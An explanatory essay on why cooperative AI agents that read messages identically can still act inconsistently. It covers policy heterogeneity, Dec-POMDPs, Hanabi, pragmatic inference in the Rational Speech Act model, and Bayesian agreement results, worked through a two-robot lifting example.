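# Why agents that interpret messages identically can still act inconsistently: policy heterogeneity and coordination failure in multi-agent systems

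## How does a message become a joint action?

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents, such as robots, driverless cars or language models, that work toward one goal while each chooses its own actions. No agent sees everything, so they send each other messages. Engineers have long judged a message by whether it arrives intact, and more recently by whether the receiver recovers its meaning. A team whose messages pass both tests can still fail, because two agents may agree on what a message means and then choose actions that don't fit together. One source of such failures is policy heterogeneity, which means that agents choose different actions when given the same information.

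Weaver's essay in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published with Claude Shannon's theory of information in 1949, separated three problems: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way. Coordination failure belongs to the third problem, but Weaver's wording fits a sender who wants something from a receiver. In a team, the sender acts too, so the receiver's conduct has to fit what the sender is about to do.

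*Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G* (Seo, Seon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on future wireless networks, breaks the path from meaning to action into steps. The receiver reconstructs the message's meaning and uses it to update its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world. The receiver's policy, its rule for choosing actions, then selects an action based on that belief. A team needs one more step, because the world responds to everyone's actions at once. The full sequence is message, interpretation, belief, policy, action and joint outcome. Interpretation covers both what the message states and what the receiver concludes from the sender's choice to send it.

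### Two robots and a load

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. Two humanoid robots are lifting a heavy object together. The leading robot detects a sudden shift of weight to the left and transmits a short token that stands for this event. The other robot reconstructs the meaning perfectly. Its policy, a product of its own training, answers a leftward shift with a stabilising step backward. The leader's policy assumes a different answer, an upward push that keeps the load in balance. The lift fails, although nothing went wrong in the transmission or the understanding of the message. (The remedy in the paper is a sender that predicts the receiver's reaction before it transmits.)

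In a simplified version, each robot can either lift (push upward) or step back, and the team earns 10 if both do the same thing and 0 if they do not.

| | Follower lifts | Follower steps back |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader lifts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Leader steps back** | 0 | 10 |

Each cell holds a single number because the robots share the payoff. In the failed lift, the leader pushes up, the follower steps back, and the team gets 0. Yet stepping back is the right move when the partner also steps back, so an engineer who examined the follower alone would find no fault in it.

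If the leader lifts with probability *p* and the follower independently lifts with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10 × [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]. The robots earn 10 if both always lift, and 0 if one always lifts and the other always steps back. If the leader is equally likely to lift or step back (*p* = 1/2), the expected payoff is 5 for any *q*, so neither the follower's choice nor a better understanding of the load changes it.

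### The model behind the example

Researchers usually describe such teams with a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it (Markov decision process), that the agents do not see the state directly (partially observable), and that each agent chooses its action from its own information (decentralised). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by the following elements, matched here to the two robots.

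| Element | Symbol | In the lifting task |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 𝕀 | The leader and the follower |
| States, with starting probabilities | S, b₀ | The load's position and balance, both robots' posture and grip |
| Actions of agent *i* | Aᵢ | Lift or step back; for the leader, also sending a message |
| Transition probabilities | T(s, **a**, s′) | How the load and the robots move after both have acted |
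| Observations of agent *i* | Oᵢ | Force readings in that robot's own hands; for the follower, also the message |
| Observation probabilities | O(**a**, s′, **o**) | How reliable the sensors and the radio link are |
| Shared reward | R(s, **a**) | 10 for matching moves, 0 otherwise |
| Horizon and discount | H, γ | How long the task lasts, and how much less a later reward counts |

A bold letter stands for a list with one entry per agent, so **a** is the pair of actions the two robots take. At every step, each agent acts, the state changes, each agent receives its private observation, and the team receives one reward.

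Because a single observation rarely reveals the state, an agent does better to remember. Its history, hᵢ, is the record of everything it has done and observed so far. Its policy, πᵢ, assigns to every possible history an action, or a probability for each action. The joint policy **π** is the collection of all the agents' policies, and the team's aim is to make its joint return as large as possible. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the return as

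J(**π**) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ],

the expected sum of rewards over time, with the reward at step *t* scaled down by γᵗ. If the robots make a single decision, J is just the expected payoff from the small table. What matters most in the formula is its argument. J takes the whole joint policy, so a follower's policy has no return of its own until someone specifies the leader's.

As Amato points out, sending a message can count as an action and receiving one as an observation, so messages need no separate machinery. The leader's report becomes another entry in the follower's history, next to the force readings, and the model does not specify what the follower does with it. Suppose the only possible messages are "shifted left" and "shifted right", and the follower can either lift or step back. If it always responds to the same message with the same action, it has four possible policies: lift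 on both, step back on both, lift only on "left", or lift only on "right". A robot could understand both messages perfectly and follow any of the four.

The number of possible joint policies grows very quickly. For four agents with four actions and five observations each, and histories ten steps long, Amato counts about 10 to the power of 23.5 million, so teams that learn separately can easily settle on different ones. The same model also covers language models. Amato describes recent work in which the observation is the prompt an agent receives, the action is its complete response, and all the agents share a reward.

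### What can differ between two agents

The list of elements doesn't include belief because a policy maps history directly to action. It is still useful to divide the policy into two stages, from history to belief and from belief to action, because this distinguishes a robot that misjudges the load from one that judges it correctly but reacts unexpectedly. Two agents that receive the same message can then differ in three respects.

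Agents can differ in what they observe. The follower may detect a slipping grip that the leader's sensors cannot. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) define two agents as heterogeneous in observation if the sets of things they can observe differ, or if in at least one state they have different probabilities of observing the same thing.

Two agents with the same evidence can still hold different beliefs if one takes a leftward shift as a sign of a failing grip and the other takes it as a sign of an uneven load.

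Agents can also differ in the action they choose once they have formed a belief. Hu and colleagues define two agents as heterogeneous in policy if their possible observations differ, if their possible actions differ, or if their action probabilities differ on even one observation. This definition does not separate belief from policy, so a disagreement about the load would count as a difference of policy. To trace a failure to its cause, it helps to use a stricter test and ask whether the agents would still act differently if they had the same information and drew the same conclusions from it. Hu and colleagues' classification also includes differences of objective, which a Dec-POMDP excludes by giving every agent the same reward.

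Training history shapes how a robot forms beliefs about the load from its force sensor readings, and the policy that turns those beliefs into movement. It does not change the readings themselves. Seo and colleagues mention robots trained in different simulators with slightly different physics. For instance, a robot trained in a simulator with slippery floors might learn to avoid stepping back, while its partner learned to rely on stepping back.

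Even that much difference is unnecessary. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game with the same payoffs as the robots' table. Pairs of simple learners started from scratch, tried both actions, and gradually favoured whichever had given higher payoffs. They learned to coordinate quickly, but about half of the pairs settled on one matching combination and half on the other. All the pairs used the same method and played the same game, and chance in the early rounds decided which combination each pair settled on.

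Agents with identical hardware can also act differently, so two robots from the same production line can still drop a load they are carrying together. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related formal point that different behaviour under one particular policy does not by itself establish that two agents are of structurally different types.

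### Why a shared goal is not enough

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents can fail, treats miscoordination as a separate category from conflict. Miscoordination arises when agents have a clear mutual objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. In the survey, a mutual objective means that the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, as two teammates do when they win together or not at all. Two contestants who want the same prize don't have a mutual objective if only one can win it, because their interests are opposed. The lifting robots are in the teammates' position, so neither could gain by deceiving the other or by leaving it to do the work.

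The agents must still choose between two equally good ways of succeeding. Lifting together and stepping back together are both Nash equilibria, combinations from which no agent can do better by changing its own action alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, having several equilibria does little harm, because each player can take its part from a different one without losing payoff. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) stress in *The Hanabi Challenge* that team games lack this property. If the leader takes its part from the "lift" equilibrium and the follower from the "step back" equilibrium, the team gets nothing even though both agents chose sensibly.

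*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a small experiment with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old. One copy learned a US rule of yielding to emergency vehicles by moving right, and the other learned an Indian rule of moving left. A vision model described the traffic scene to both. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Because the researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, the result is little evidence of how often such conflicts occur in practice. It does show that sharing a goal and a description of the scene doesn't prevent coordination failure when agents' rules conflict.

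The survey suggests that one agent announce what it intends to do and the others follow. If their preferences are identical, the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The survey therefore expects miscoordination to ease as AI systems become better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. In the lifting example, however, the leader only reported a fact about the load and left the response open. To announce an action as well, it would have needed time for another message and would have had to recognise that the response was in doubt. The survey acknowledges that both difficulties remain, because some situations demand split-second decisions and agents do not always know what they need to coordinate on.

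### Hanabi, the standard test

Much of the experimental evidence on these questions comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard and colleagues proposed it as a challenge for AI research because it combines a common goal, private information and very limited communication.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or give a hint that points out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack recovers one. If a played card does not fit any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Each correctly placed card is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25.

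Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify the colour and rank of every card it needs to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than it states. A player who is told that a certain card is red may reason that a teammate probably wouldn't have used a hint on it unless it were playable, and so play it without knowing its rank. A player with other habits might hold on to the same card after the same hint. Both understand correctly which card is red, but whether the hint succeeds depends on which of them receives it.

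The game fits the Dec-POMDP neatly. The state is the arrangement of all the cards, each player's private observation is the view of the other hands, and hints are ordinary actions that use up a turn. The game is still used to test language models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The best scored around 15 points, against more than 20 for specialist human players. Scores from different studies need care to compare, because the published rules give 0 to a team that loses all three lives, whereas this paper, like much earlier research, credits the team with the cards it had placed by then.

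## When do two agents count as reading a message the same way?

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) gives the example of a Hanabi player whose partner tells them that one of their cards is green. Anyone would learn the card's colour from this hint. If the partners have a convention of revealing a card's colour only when the card is playable, the player also learns that it is safe to play. A player without that convention would learn only the colour.

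The colour is the hint's literal content: what a message states, whatever the sender's reasons for sending it. That the card is playable is inferred content, which a receiver concludes from the fact that this sender chose this message now. To tell them apart, imagine that the partner had picked the hint at random. The card would still be green and the player's other cards would still not be, because the rules of the game guarantee both. But nobody could conclude from a random hint that the partner wanted the card played. (Hu, Lerer and colleagues build a training method on this idea, to produce agents that rely on literal content alone.)

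### From words to inferred content

Cognitive scientists have a standard mathematical model of inferred content, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, trace its central idea to the philosopher Paul Grice. A listener assumes that the speaker is trying to be helpful and works backward from the words to what a helpful speaker must have meant.

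The model has three layers. A literal listener, L₀, considers only whether the words are true. A speaker, S₁, chooses words by predicting their effect on that literal listener. A pragmatic listener, L₁, hears the words and asks which situation would have led such a speaker to choose them. In symbols:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

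Here *s* is a possible state of the world and *u* is an utterance. P(s) is the probability the listener assigned to *s* before hearing *u*, ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if it is false, and C(u) is the effort of saying *u*. The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the most useful words, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through a case with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind, may say only one colour or shape word, and says "blue". The literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. The pragmatic listener also considers what else she could have said. If she meant the blue circle, "circle" would have identified it with certainty and "blue" only half the time, so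 she would have said "blue" with probability 1/3 (with α = 1 and no penalty for any word). If she meant the blue square, "blue" and "square" would have been equally useful, so she would have said "blue" with probability 1/2. The odds of 1/2 to 1/3 lead the pragmatic listener to assign 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle.

The result depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker. With α = 2, a more careful speaker, the same calculation gives the blue square a probability of about 0.71. If the listener thinks she picks the best word every time, the probability is 1. All these listeners agree about which objects are blue. RSA models normally treat literal meanings as common ground between speaker and listener (Degen, 2023, *The Rational Speech Act Framework*), so any disagreement must come from something other than literal meaning.

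Listeners can disagree about a message because they take the speaker to be performing different kinds of act. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which applies RSA to language models, adds rules for when a speaker may say a sentence, and those rules differ between asserting the sentence and reading it out. It leaves RSA's literal listener unchanged.

### The objection from misunderstanding

If so much of what a message conveys is inferred, a sceptic can argue that agents who act inconsistently on a message must have interpreted it differently.

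1. To interpret a message is to work out what its sender meant by it.
2. What a sender means includes what she implies as well as what she states.
3. So two agents who draw different conclusions from a message have not interpreted it identically.
4. Agents who act inconsistently after a message have always drawn different conclusions from it.
5. So they never interpreted it identically, and the supposed puzzle is ordinary misunderstanding.

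The second premise has good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. If Alan understands only that she has to work, he has missed that she answered his question. On this view, fully understanding a speaker requires knowing what she implied.

If one player plays the green card after the hint and another waits, the sceptic is right that they interpreted the hint differently. They agree on its literal content but not on its inferred content, which is also part of what the hint conveyed. Which of them misunderstood depends on how their partner uses hints. The player who waits has misunderstood if the partner reveals colours only for playable cards, while the player who acts has misunderstood if the partner points out colours to protect valuable cards from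 being discarded.

People split in this way even in very simple games. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, showed participants three coloured shapes and a message, supposedly from an earlier player, that referred to one of them. Each message was a symbol for a colour or a shape. In one type of puzzle, the symbol meant red and the objects were a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle. Senders had a symbol for triangles but none for squares, so a listener who considered the alternatives would choose the red square. Participants were right on 99% of the unambiguous puzzles, so they had no trouble with the literal content. Based on the ambiguous ones, a statistical model sorted 254 people into three groups. 86 chose roughly as literal listeners would, 101 reasoned about the sender even in harder puzzles, and 67 did so only in easier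 ones. The boundaries are soft, since scores varied gradually and some people in each group had probably guessed well or badly. But Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, had already found in a smaller sample that a model with a mixture of reasoners predicted people's choices better than one where everybody reasoned alike.

RSA's fit to average behaviour is weaker evidence, because averages can hide how individuals reason. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* found that in one-shot online games, a simple literal model combined with listeners' prior expectations did at least as well as RSA. Speakers in the same games, however, favoured informative words. RSA is therefore a safer account of what a listener could infer than of what every listener does.

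A mismatch can greatly reduce how well artificial agents perform together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested Hanabi agents that had learned to hint at a card's rank to tell a partner to play it. These agents averaged 22.81 points out of 25 with a partner that used the same signal, and 4.05 with one that used colour instead. Both kinds of partner received true hints under the same rules. The second score exaggerates how often the agents went wrong, because a team that lost all three lives scored zero. The two kinds of agent may also have differed in ways unrelated to hints.

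Two agents can agree on what a message states but give it different weight as evidence. In the lifting task, the leader reports that the load has shifted left. Both agents take the message to state exactly that, and both know that the leader sent it because its sensor registered a shift. The leader trusts the sensor, but the follower knows it has drifted before and still thinks the load is probably level.

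The two agents interpreted the message identically if interpretation covers only what the message conveys, but not if it also includes the belief each agent is left with. RSA doesn't settle which definition to use, because its pragmatic listener combines reasoning about the speaker with prior expectations in a single step. Scontras and colleagues offer a way to separate the two by comparing what a listener believes after reasoning about the speaker with what the same listener would have believed from the literal meaning alone. A listener who had thought the blue circle twice as likely as the blue square would still favour the circle after hearing "blue", but by less than the literal meaning warrants, which shows that the listener took the speaker's hint toward the square into account.

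Under the wider definition, a juror who understands every word of a witness's testimony but disbelieves it would, awkwardly, count as having misinterpreted the witness. The narrower definition separates understanding from agreement, and it fits the sequence from message to joint action, in which belief comes after interpretation. Seo and colleagues make the same distinction, using "semantic alignment" for shared interpretation and "reasoning alignment" for the coherence of belief updates and policies. A sceptic may still prefer the wider definition, but the objection then depends on a choice of words.

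Now suppose that both robots trust the sensor and are equally sure that the load has shifted left. The leader pushes up, the follower steps back, and the lift fails. They drew the same conclusions from the message but acted differently, so the sceptic's fourth premise is false.

Two robots can read a message the same way and still hold different beliefs about each other. The follower may have stepped back because it expected the leader to do the same. That expectation was wrong, but the follower held it before the message arrived, and the message was about the load, so the follower did not misread it. The robots can also act differently when their expectations are the same. If each thinks the other is equally likely to lift or step back, both moves have an expected payoff of 5, and each robot can break the tie in its own way.

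Hu, Lerer and colleagues mention an even simpler example, a one-step game with the same structure as the robots' payoff table, one possible state of the world and no messages. Agents from separate training runs could fail to match there too, even though they would have nothing to misunderstand.

If we count the response itself as part of the interpretation, identical interpretation guarantees identical action, but only by definition, and engineers would still need another word for what the robots had in common. This definition also requires more than strict theories of communication do. *Communication in the Face of Mismatch* quotes the philosopher Begby, who in 2013 listed among the minimal conditions for communication that speaker and hearer have the same proposition in mind. Two robots can meet that condition and still drop the load because they respond differently.

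### Coordination without a shared reading

Sceptics and engineers both tend to assume that members of a team need to interpret messages the same way. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using simulated agents that invented their own signals.

In each round, one agent (the sender) saw a red or green light and sent a signal. Another (the receiver) saw only the signal and opened or closed a switch. Each colour had one right action, and both agents received 1 if the receiver chose it and −1 if not. Nobody told them which action went with which colour, and the sender never saw what the receiver did. Agents took both roles over time and kept using signals that had led to rewards. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. Each run gave the agents 10,000 rounds to settle on a code and another 10,000 with new partners.

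Pairs of agents learned to earn the full reward. Yet in only about half of the rounds did the receiver do what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. The average concealed two opposite outcomes. In about 40% of the runs the partners almost always used signals alike, and in another 40% they almost never did. Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Two agents, A and B, can then succeed every time with these habits:

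| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving *x* | On receiving *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | *x* | *y* | closes | opens |
| **Agent B** | *y* | *x* | opens | closes |

When A sees red, it sends *x*, and B correctly opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends *y*, and A also correctly opens the switch. Messages from A to B can therefore use a different code from messages from B to A.

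It is debatable whether to call this a misunderstanding, since A and B resemble a couple who each speak their own language and understand the other's. The experiment also measures interpretation by the action an agent would choose, and under that definition the robots' failure would count as a misreading. Still, if A assumes that B responds to *x* as A would, it will wrongly conclude that B closed the switch on red, and so learn the wrong rule about which action earns the reward.

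The arrangement broke down when a third agent joined. A sent the newcomer *x* when the light was red, and B sent it *x* when the light was green, so no single response to *x* could be right for both. Average reward ended at 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. The shortfall came from pairs that used signals in opposite ways, while pairs that used them the same way learned to coordinate with the newcomer. The design was partly responsible, because the agents kept one set of habits for all partners and had stopped exploring at random halfway through the first phase. Agents that tracked who was speaking, or kept exploring, might have recovered.

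When three agents learned together from the start and all of them interacted, 98% of rounds ended with a shared reading, and a fourth agent could join without lasting loss. If agent C has to respond correctly to both A and B, then A and B must send the same signals, and if both have to respond correctly to C, they must react to signals in the same way. When every agent is in C's position, they must all use the same code for both sending and receiving.

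In another experiment, two of the three agents could interact only with the third during the first phase. The team earned nearly the full reward, but the agents' readings matched in only half of the rounds, and once the two could interact, average reward ended at 0.71. A version with four agents in two groups gave a similar result. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code requires at least three agents, all able to interact with one another. They found the same pattern with unequal rewards and with three colours and three actions.

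The restricted experiment also implies that the two agents kept apart can learn identical habits from the same partner and still fail to coordinate when they meet, because each sends in one code and responds in another. Sharing habits is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coordination, and the other examples show the same for sharing literal and inferred content.

| | Coordinated | Not coordinated |
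|---|---|---|
| **Shared reading** | Two Hanabi players both take "green" to mean "playable", and the card goes onto its stack. | Both robots conclude that the load has shifted left, but one lifts and the other steps back. |
| **No shared reading** | Agents A and B use *x* and *y* in opposite ways and always earn the reward. | A Hanabi player reveals a colour to protect a card, and the partner plays it. |

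## How can the same message produce different beliefs?

Bayes' rule gives the belief an agent should hold after receiving a message, and it has several inputs besides the message. In the lifting task, suppose the load is either slipping or secure. After a report arrives, the probability that it is slipping is

P(slipping | report) = P(report | slipping) · P(slipping) / [P(report | slipping) · P(slipping) + P(report | secure) · P(secure)].

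P(slipping) is the prior, the probability the robot assigned before the report, and the result is the posterior. P(report | slipping) and P(report | secure) are the likelihoods, which measure how often the report occurs in each state. A report is evidence of slipping only if it is more common when the load is slipping than when the load is secure.

Suppose a sensor fixed to the load broadcasts the same message, "shifted left", to both robots. Both understand it and believe the load has moved. They still have to judge whether it moved because the grip is failing or because something inside the crate settled harmlessly.

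### One report, two beliefs

Both robots start with a probability of 0.2 that the load is slipping, and both expect the report with probability 0.8 if it is. Their estimates differ only for a secure load. Robot 1 saw few harmless shifts in its simulator, so it learned to expect the report with probability 0.2 when the load is secure. Robot 2 saw many in its own simulator and learned a probability of 0.6.

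Robot 1: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

Robot 2: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

Both robots follow the same rule, which is to step back if they believe the probability of slipping is above 0.4 and to lift otherwise. Robot 1 steps back, robot 2 lifts, and the team earns 0. If both had believed the probability was 0.5, or both 0.25, they would have chosen the same action and earned 10.

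Each robot applied Bayes' rule correctly to what it had learned in training. Which belief is more accurate depends on how often loads shift harmlessly where the robots now work. Real agents, including language models, also make mistakes when updating their beliefs.

Different priors can also produce different beliefs. Suppose both robots use robot 1's likelihoods, so the report multiplies the odds of slipping by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Robot 1 starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and ends at even odds, a probability of 0.5. Robot 2, which trained with a better gripper, starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and ends at odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Robot 2 therefore lifts while robot 1 steps back.

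A private observation can also make beliefs differ after the same message. Suppose both robots start with a probability of 0.2 that the load is slipping and use the same likelihoods for the report, but robot 2 also has a pressure sensor in its hand, which reads "firm" or "loose". A firm reading has a probability of 0.3 if the load is slipping and 0.9 if it is secure. (Given the state of the load, the reading does not depend on the report.) The report brings both robots to even odds. Robot 2 also gets a firm reading, which divides its odds by three, so it ends at 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. Again, only robot 1 steps back.

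### When a difference in belief changes the action

The difference between the posteriors of 0.5 and 0.25 did harm only because the threshold of 0.4 lay between them. In the original example, a robot's posterior is 0.4 if it estimates a 0.3 probability that a secure load would produce the report. Pairs of robots with other estimates would fare as follows.

| Estimates of P(report given secure) | Posteriors | Gap | Actions |
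|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 and 0.31 | 0.41 and 0.39 | 0.02 | One steps back, one lifts |
| 0.05 and 0.29 | 0.80 and 0.41 | 0.39 | Both step back |
| 0.31 and 0.90 | 0.39 and 0.18 | 0.21 | Both lift |

The robots in the top row drop the load even though their beliefs are nearly identical, while those in the middle row coordinate perfectly despite disagreeing widely about the danger.

The size of the gap between two beliefs is still informative when the task is unknown. If the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls between the two beliefs would equal the size of the gap. Once an engineer knows the threshold, it is more useful to check which side of it each belief is on.

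The robots switch abruptly between lifting and stepping back because those are their only two moves. If they adjusted their force smoothly as their beliefs changed, a gap of 0.02 between their beliefs would lead them to apply only slightly different amounts of force. Adding a third option, such as pausing whenever the probability is between 0.35 and 0.45, replaces one boundary with two, but it could still help if pausing while a partner lifts does less damage than stepping back.

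### What it takes to agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two rational agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the agents have seen different things and neither tells the other what they saw.

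The proof in Liang (2022), *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, divides all possible situations into groups, where robot 1 cannot tell apart the situations within a group, and does the same for robot 2. It then takes the smallest set that contains the true situation and consists of whole groups for both robots. The robots' common knowledge is exactly that the true situation lies in this set. If it is common knowledge that robot 1's posterior is *q*₁, then robot 1 must hold *q*₁ in every one of its groups inside the set. The probability of slipping across the whole set is an average over those groups, so it is also *q*₁. The same argument for robot 2 gives *q*₂. With a common prior, the set has only one probability of slipping, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

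Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In an example of Liang's, four situations are equally likely, and two agents estimate the probability that the true one is 1 or 4. The true situation is 2. The first agent knows only that it is 1 or 2, so its estimate is 1/2. The second knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so its estimate is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the second agent cannot rule out situation 3, where the first would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1, so the posteriors are not common knowledge.

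Agents can get the information they lack by talking to each other. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied two agents with a common prior who repeatedly tell each other their posteriors and update on what they hear. If each agent can distinguish only finitely many situations, they always end up agreeing. The robots with the pressure sensor need only one round. Robot 1 announces 0.5 and robot 2 announces 0.25. Robot 1 knows that robot 2 would have announced 0.875 after a loose reading, so it infers that the reading was firm and also moves to 0.25.

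The process can also appear to have stopped while people are still learning from it. Liang describes two people, Bob and Carly, and nine equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 9. The true situation is 1, and they discuss the probability that it is 3 or 4. Bob can tell only whether the situation is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Carly only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Bob announces 1/3, Carly announces 1/2, and both then repeat the same numbers. If Bob had been in the group 4–6, Carly's first 1/2 would have told him that the situation was 4, and he would have announced 1 instead of repeating 1/3. Carly therefore learns from his repetition that the situation is 1, 2 or 3, and she moves to 1/3.

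Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that agents can disagree for any number of rounds without changing their minds, then suddenly agree. A team that ends its discussion because nobody is changing their mind may therefore stop too early.

Agents can agree without having used everything they collectively know. In another of Liang's examples, both agents start with a belief of 1/2 and have nothing further to say, although pooling their observations would have made them certain. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) studied many agents and two equally likely states in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*. They proved that if the agents' private signals are independent given the state and come from the same distribution, any group that reaches agreement holds the belief it would have formed from all the signals together.

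The agents may not even need to announce probabilities. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2018) describes agents who repeatedly pick whichever of two states they think more likely, a threshold of 0.5, and see only their neighbours' picks. If the agents' initial beliefs vary continuously, they eventually agree on the best pick. But this result is about the long run, and two robots holding a slipping load may have time for only one choice.

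### Which disagreements survive an exchange

Exchanging posteriors resolves the disagreement caused by the pressure sensor, because the robots lacked only common knowledge of their posteriors. It doesn't resolve a disagreement caused by different priors. When robot 2 announces 0.31, robot 1 already knows that robot 2 started at 0.1 and has seen no evidence besides the message, so robot 1 learns nothing and stays at 0.5. Their posteriors are now common knowledge but still differ. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a common prior.

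Different likelihoods also violate the common-prior condition in Aumann's theorem, even though both robots in that example started with a probability of 0.2 that the load was slipping. The prior in the theorem covers every combination of what may be true and what the agents may observe, so agents with different likelihoods have different priors.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slipping, report** | 0.16 | 0.16 |
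| **Slipping, no report** | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Secure, report** | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| **Secure, no report** | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The two columns already differ before the sensor sends anything.

Whether talking can help here depends on how the robots treat their own estimates. Suppose robot 1 bases its 0.2 on 20 reports in 100 lifts of a secure load, and robot 2 bases its 0.6 on 60 reports in another 100. If both treat these counts as samples of the same world, they can pool them like any other private observations and get 80 in 200, or 0.4. Both posteriors then become 0.33, and both robots lift.

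Willingness to share is not enough, because a trained neural network may hold such a frequency only implicitly, in its weights, with no count to report. The two simulators also had different physics, so an average of the two may not describe a real load.

### Disagreement after unlimited shared data

These differences can persist even when agents keep seeing the same evidence. Economists have often justified the assumption of a common prior by arguing that people who see the same evidence for long enough should come to believe the same things. They do if they know how often each signal occurs in each state. But *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that slight doubt about those frequencies can be enough to prevent agreement forever.

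Their main example also applies to the robots, with numbers chosen here for illustration. The load is either slipping or secure and stays that way while the sensor sends both robots an endless stream of reports. Each report is either "shifted", which is correct if the load is slipping, or "steady", which is correct if it is secure. The sensor's accuracy is the fraction of its reports that are correct. Robot 1 puts 99% of its probability on accuracies between 74% and 76%, and robot 2 puts 99% on accuracies between 79% and 81%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%. Both start with a probability of 0.2 that the load is slipping.

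Now suppose that, in the long run, 75% of the reports are "shifted".

1. Both robots see this frequency, and they agree on it.
2. It has two possible explanations. Either the load is slipping and the sensor is right 75% of the time, or the load is secure and the sensor is right only 25% of the time.
3. Robot 1 expected an accuracy of about 75%. It considers that figure roughly 5,000 times as plausible as 25%, so its probability of slipping rises to 0.999.
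4. Robot 2 expected about 80%. Both 75% and 25% lie outside its band, and it considered them equally unlikely. The reports therefore favour neither explanation, and its probability of slipping stays at 0.2.

If the frequency had been 80%, robot 2 would have become convinced and robot 1 would have stayed at 0.2. Before the stream begins, each robot is nearly certain that the frequency will match its own band, so it expects to learn the truth and expects its partner not to.

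Making the robots more confident does not help if their bands do not overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for any model in which agents are certain how signals work, adding a vanishingly small amount of doubt can leave both agents almost sure that their disagreement will last.

The robots would have agreed if robot 2 had been certain that the accuracy was exactly 80%. It would then have put the shortfall down to chance, however long the stream, and concluded that the load was slipping. Liang points out that an agent like this who sees the same signal every time grows ever more confident that later signals will return to the expected mix. The agent's agreement with others depends on it never questioning its model.

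The two doubtful robots disagree only about the load. Both forecast that 75% of the sensor's future reports will say "shifted", so an engineer who tested their understanding of the sensor by asking them to predict its output would find no difference between them.

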